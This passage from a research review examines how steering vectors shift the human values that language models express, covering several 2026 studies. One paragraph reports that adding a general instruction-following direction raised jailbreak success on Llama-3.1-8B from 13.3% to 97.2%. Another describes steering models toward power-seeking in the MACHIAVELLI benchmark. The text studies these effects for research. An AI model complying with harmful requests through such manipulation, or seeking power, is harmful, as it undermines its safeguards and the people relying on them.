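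Jin and colleagues then compared the ten directions with each other. Values from the same higher-order group tended to have similar directions, as expected from Schwartz's theory, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. The researchers conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with people's, but the training texts could also explain the similarity. For all ten values, the researchers prompted for supportive texts that highlight the value's importance and suggest a satisfying conclusion, and anything these texts share will make all ten directions more alike.

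This similarity illustrates why directions and labels aren't interchangeable. If the directions for security and self-direction have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one unit of the first also adds half a unit along the second. But the steered response can recommend the safe option over the independent one, and a labeller would then give it +1 for security and −1 for self-direction.

### Intrinsic and prompted expression

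A model can express a value with or without an instruction to do so. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* investigates whether the same internal mechanism produces both kinds of expression. The researchers collected 26,334 opening requests from real conversations and generated responses with and without a system prompt that assigned a value to the model. GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of responses by whether they expressed the value. Within each set, the researchers then calculated the difference between the average activations of the two groups. This gave an intrinsic direction for the responses without the system prompt and a prompted direction for the responses with it.

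Each value's two directions overlap. To find out what each direction contributes alone, the researchers removed the overlapping part and added the remainder to Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
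| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both directions work, and their shared component seems to represent much of the meaning. The shared components for the ten values were arranged much like Schwartz's four groups, while the differences between the two directions were not. GPT-4o-mini's sorting may have contributed to this, since structure in its labels can carry over to the directions.

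Steering with the part unique to the intrinsic direction led to more varied wording. The part unique to the prompted direction concentrated the wording on obvious keywords, such as "achieve" and "excellence" for achievement, and also seemed to make the model more obedient in general. The researchers averaged the difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions over all ten values, then added it to models given harmful requests and prompts encouraging them to comply. On one set of requests, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. When a system prompt changes a model's value profile, part of the change may therefore come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

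GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses that defined the directions and also judged whether steered answers to dilemmas expressed the value more strongly than unsteered ones. This is a milder form of BaseAlign's problem, because the researchers didn't optimise the answers against GPT-4o-mini's scores. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of 300 items. However, comparing its verdicts of win, tie or loss with those of three other models gave a kappa of only about 0.44. The overall trends held with every judge, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

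Two of the tests don't rely on GPT-4o-mini to judge the outcome. One is the multiple-choice questionnaire, although the researchers chose the layer for steering partly by its results. The other is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power raised both scores, and steering towards benevolence lowered both. The MACHIAVELLI results are the most convincing in the study because they concern behaviour and the benchmark wasn't used to find the directions.

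The researchers extended their evaluation to larger models, up to Qwen2.5-32B. Steering was less reliable in a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where adding an intrinsic value vector raised questionnaire scores by 0.80 points in English but lowered them by 1.61 in Korean.

### Whether a working direction represents the value

A direction can shift a model's answers without corresponding to the value as Schwartz describes it. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* with seven steering methods on Qwen3.5-9B. Four methods derive a direction from the difference between activations on contrasting texts. The other three search for any change that makes the desired answers more likely. Both kinds were about equally good at making the model choose answers that expressed the target value.

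The two kinds differed in their effects on other values. With the first kind, the similarities between directions partly followed Schwartz's circle, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.51 in the base model. Steering towards one value also tended to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. With the second kind, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, and the effects on other values had little to do with the circle. A high success rate on the target value is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the model's own representation of that value.

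Some of the fit with the circle may arise because many texts express several values, so neighbouring values can share examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured texts with a single value label, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained. The reported p < 10⁻¹³ also overstates the significance, because the test treats the 190 pairs of values as independent although they come from only 20 directions.

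Larger models fitted the circle better within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. Training to follow instructions weakened the fit, from 0.51 to 0.33 for the best method, so the directions seem less orderly in the models people chat with. General ability doesn't guarantee a good fit, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, below the 0.41 of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

Outside researchers can't add directions to a closed model, but they can steer it with prompts. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) put examples in the prompt to strengthen security or weaken power, hedonism or stimulation. They then measured how four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, changed their ratings of actions that supported or violated each of the ten values. They report that the other values shifted in a structured way, and that interventions with similar effects on the target value could differ in how much the values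 changed together.

The effect looks small, however. The main measure, which combines the correlations between the shifts of every pair of values, ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 with prompts. If the calculation leaves out each value's correlation with itself, as it must for the measure to fall below 1, the typical correlation between the shifts of two values was only 0.03 to 0.05. The shifts were therefore barely correlated across scenarios, although prompting may still change the average scores of several values at once.

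### Moving a value and pursuing it

These experiments show that researchers can change the values a model expresses, and that the change can extend to questionnaires, games and languages they didn't use to find the direction. Observation alone can't show this. Value labels are therefore unlikely to track only incidental wording, since a change inside the model alters both the labels and the model's behaviour.

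These experiments don't show that the unmodified model was pursuing the value. Adding a direction for power makes a model seek more power in a game, but the same model may not have prioritized power before. A prompt that tells a model to put power first has a similar effect. Both results show that the model has some representation of power that can influence its output, but a model can represent power without pursuing it, as a novelist does when writing a convincing tyrant. Chen and Shen appropriately treat the ratings they collect as responses to particular situations and don't try to infer lasting dispositions from them.

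Removing a direction would test more directly than adding one whether the unmodified model relies on it. Researchers could remove the security component from a model's activations and see whether the model still recommends the safer option in ordinary dilemmas. As a control, they would remove random directions of the same size, to check that any change wasn't just general damage. If the model still gave the safe advice, it didn't need that direction to do so. A change in the advice would mean the model had been relying on a representation of security, though perhaps only to understand the question. The outcome could be measured as in *BACH-V* (2026), which gives a model the same choice repeatedly and records how the probabilities of the options shift, so no labeller has to interpret the result.
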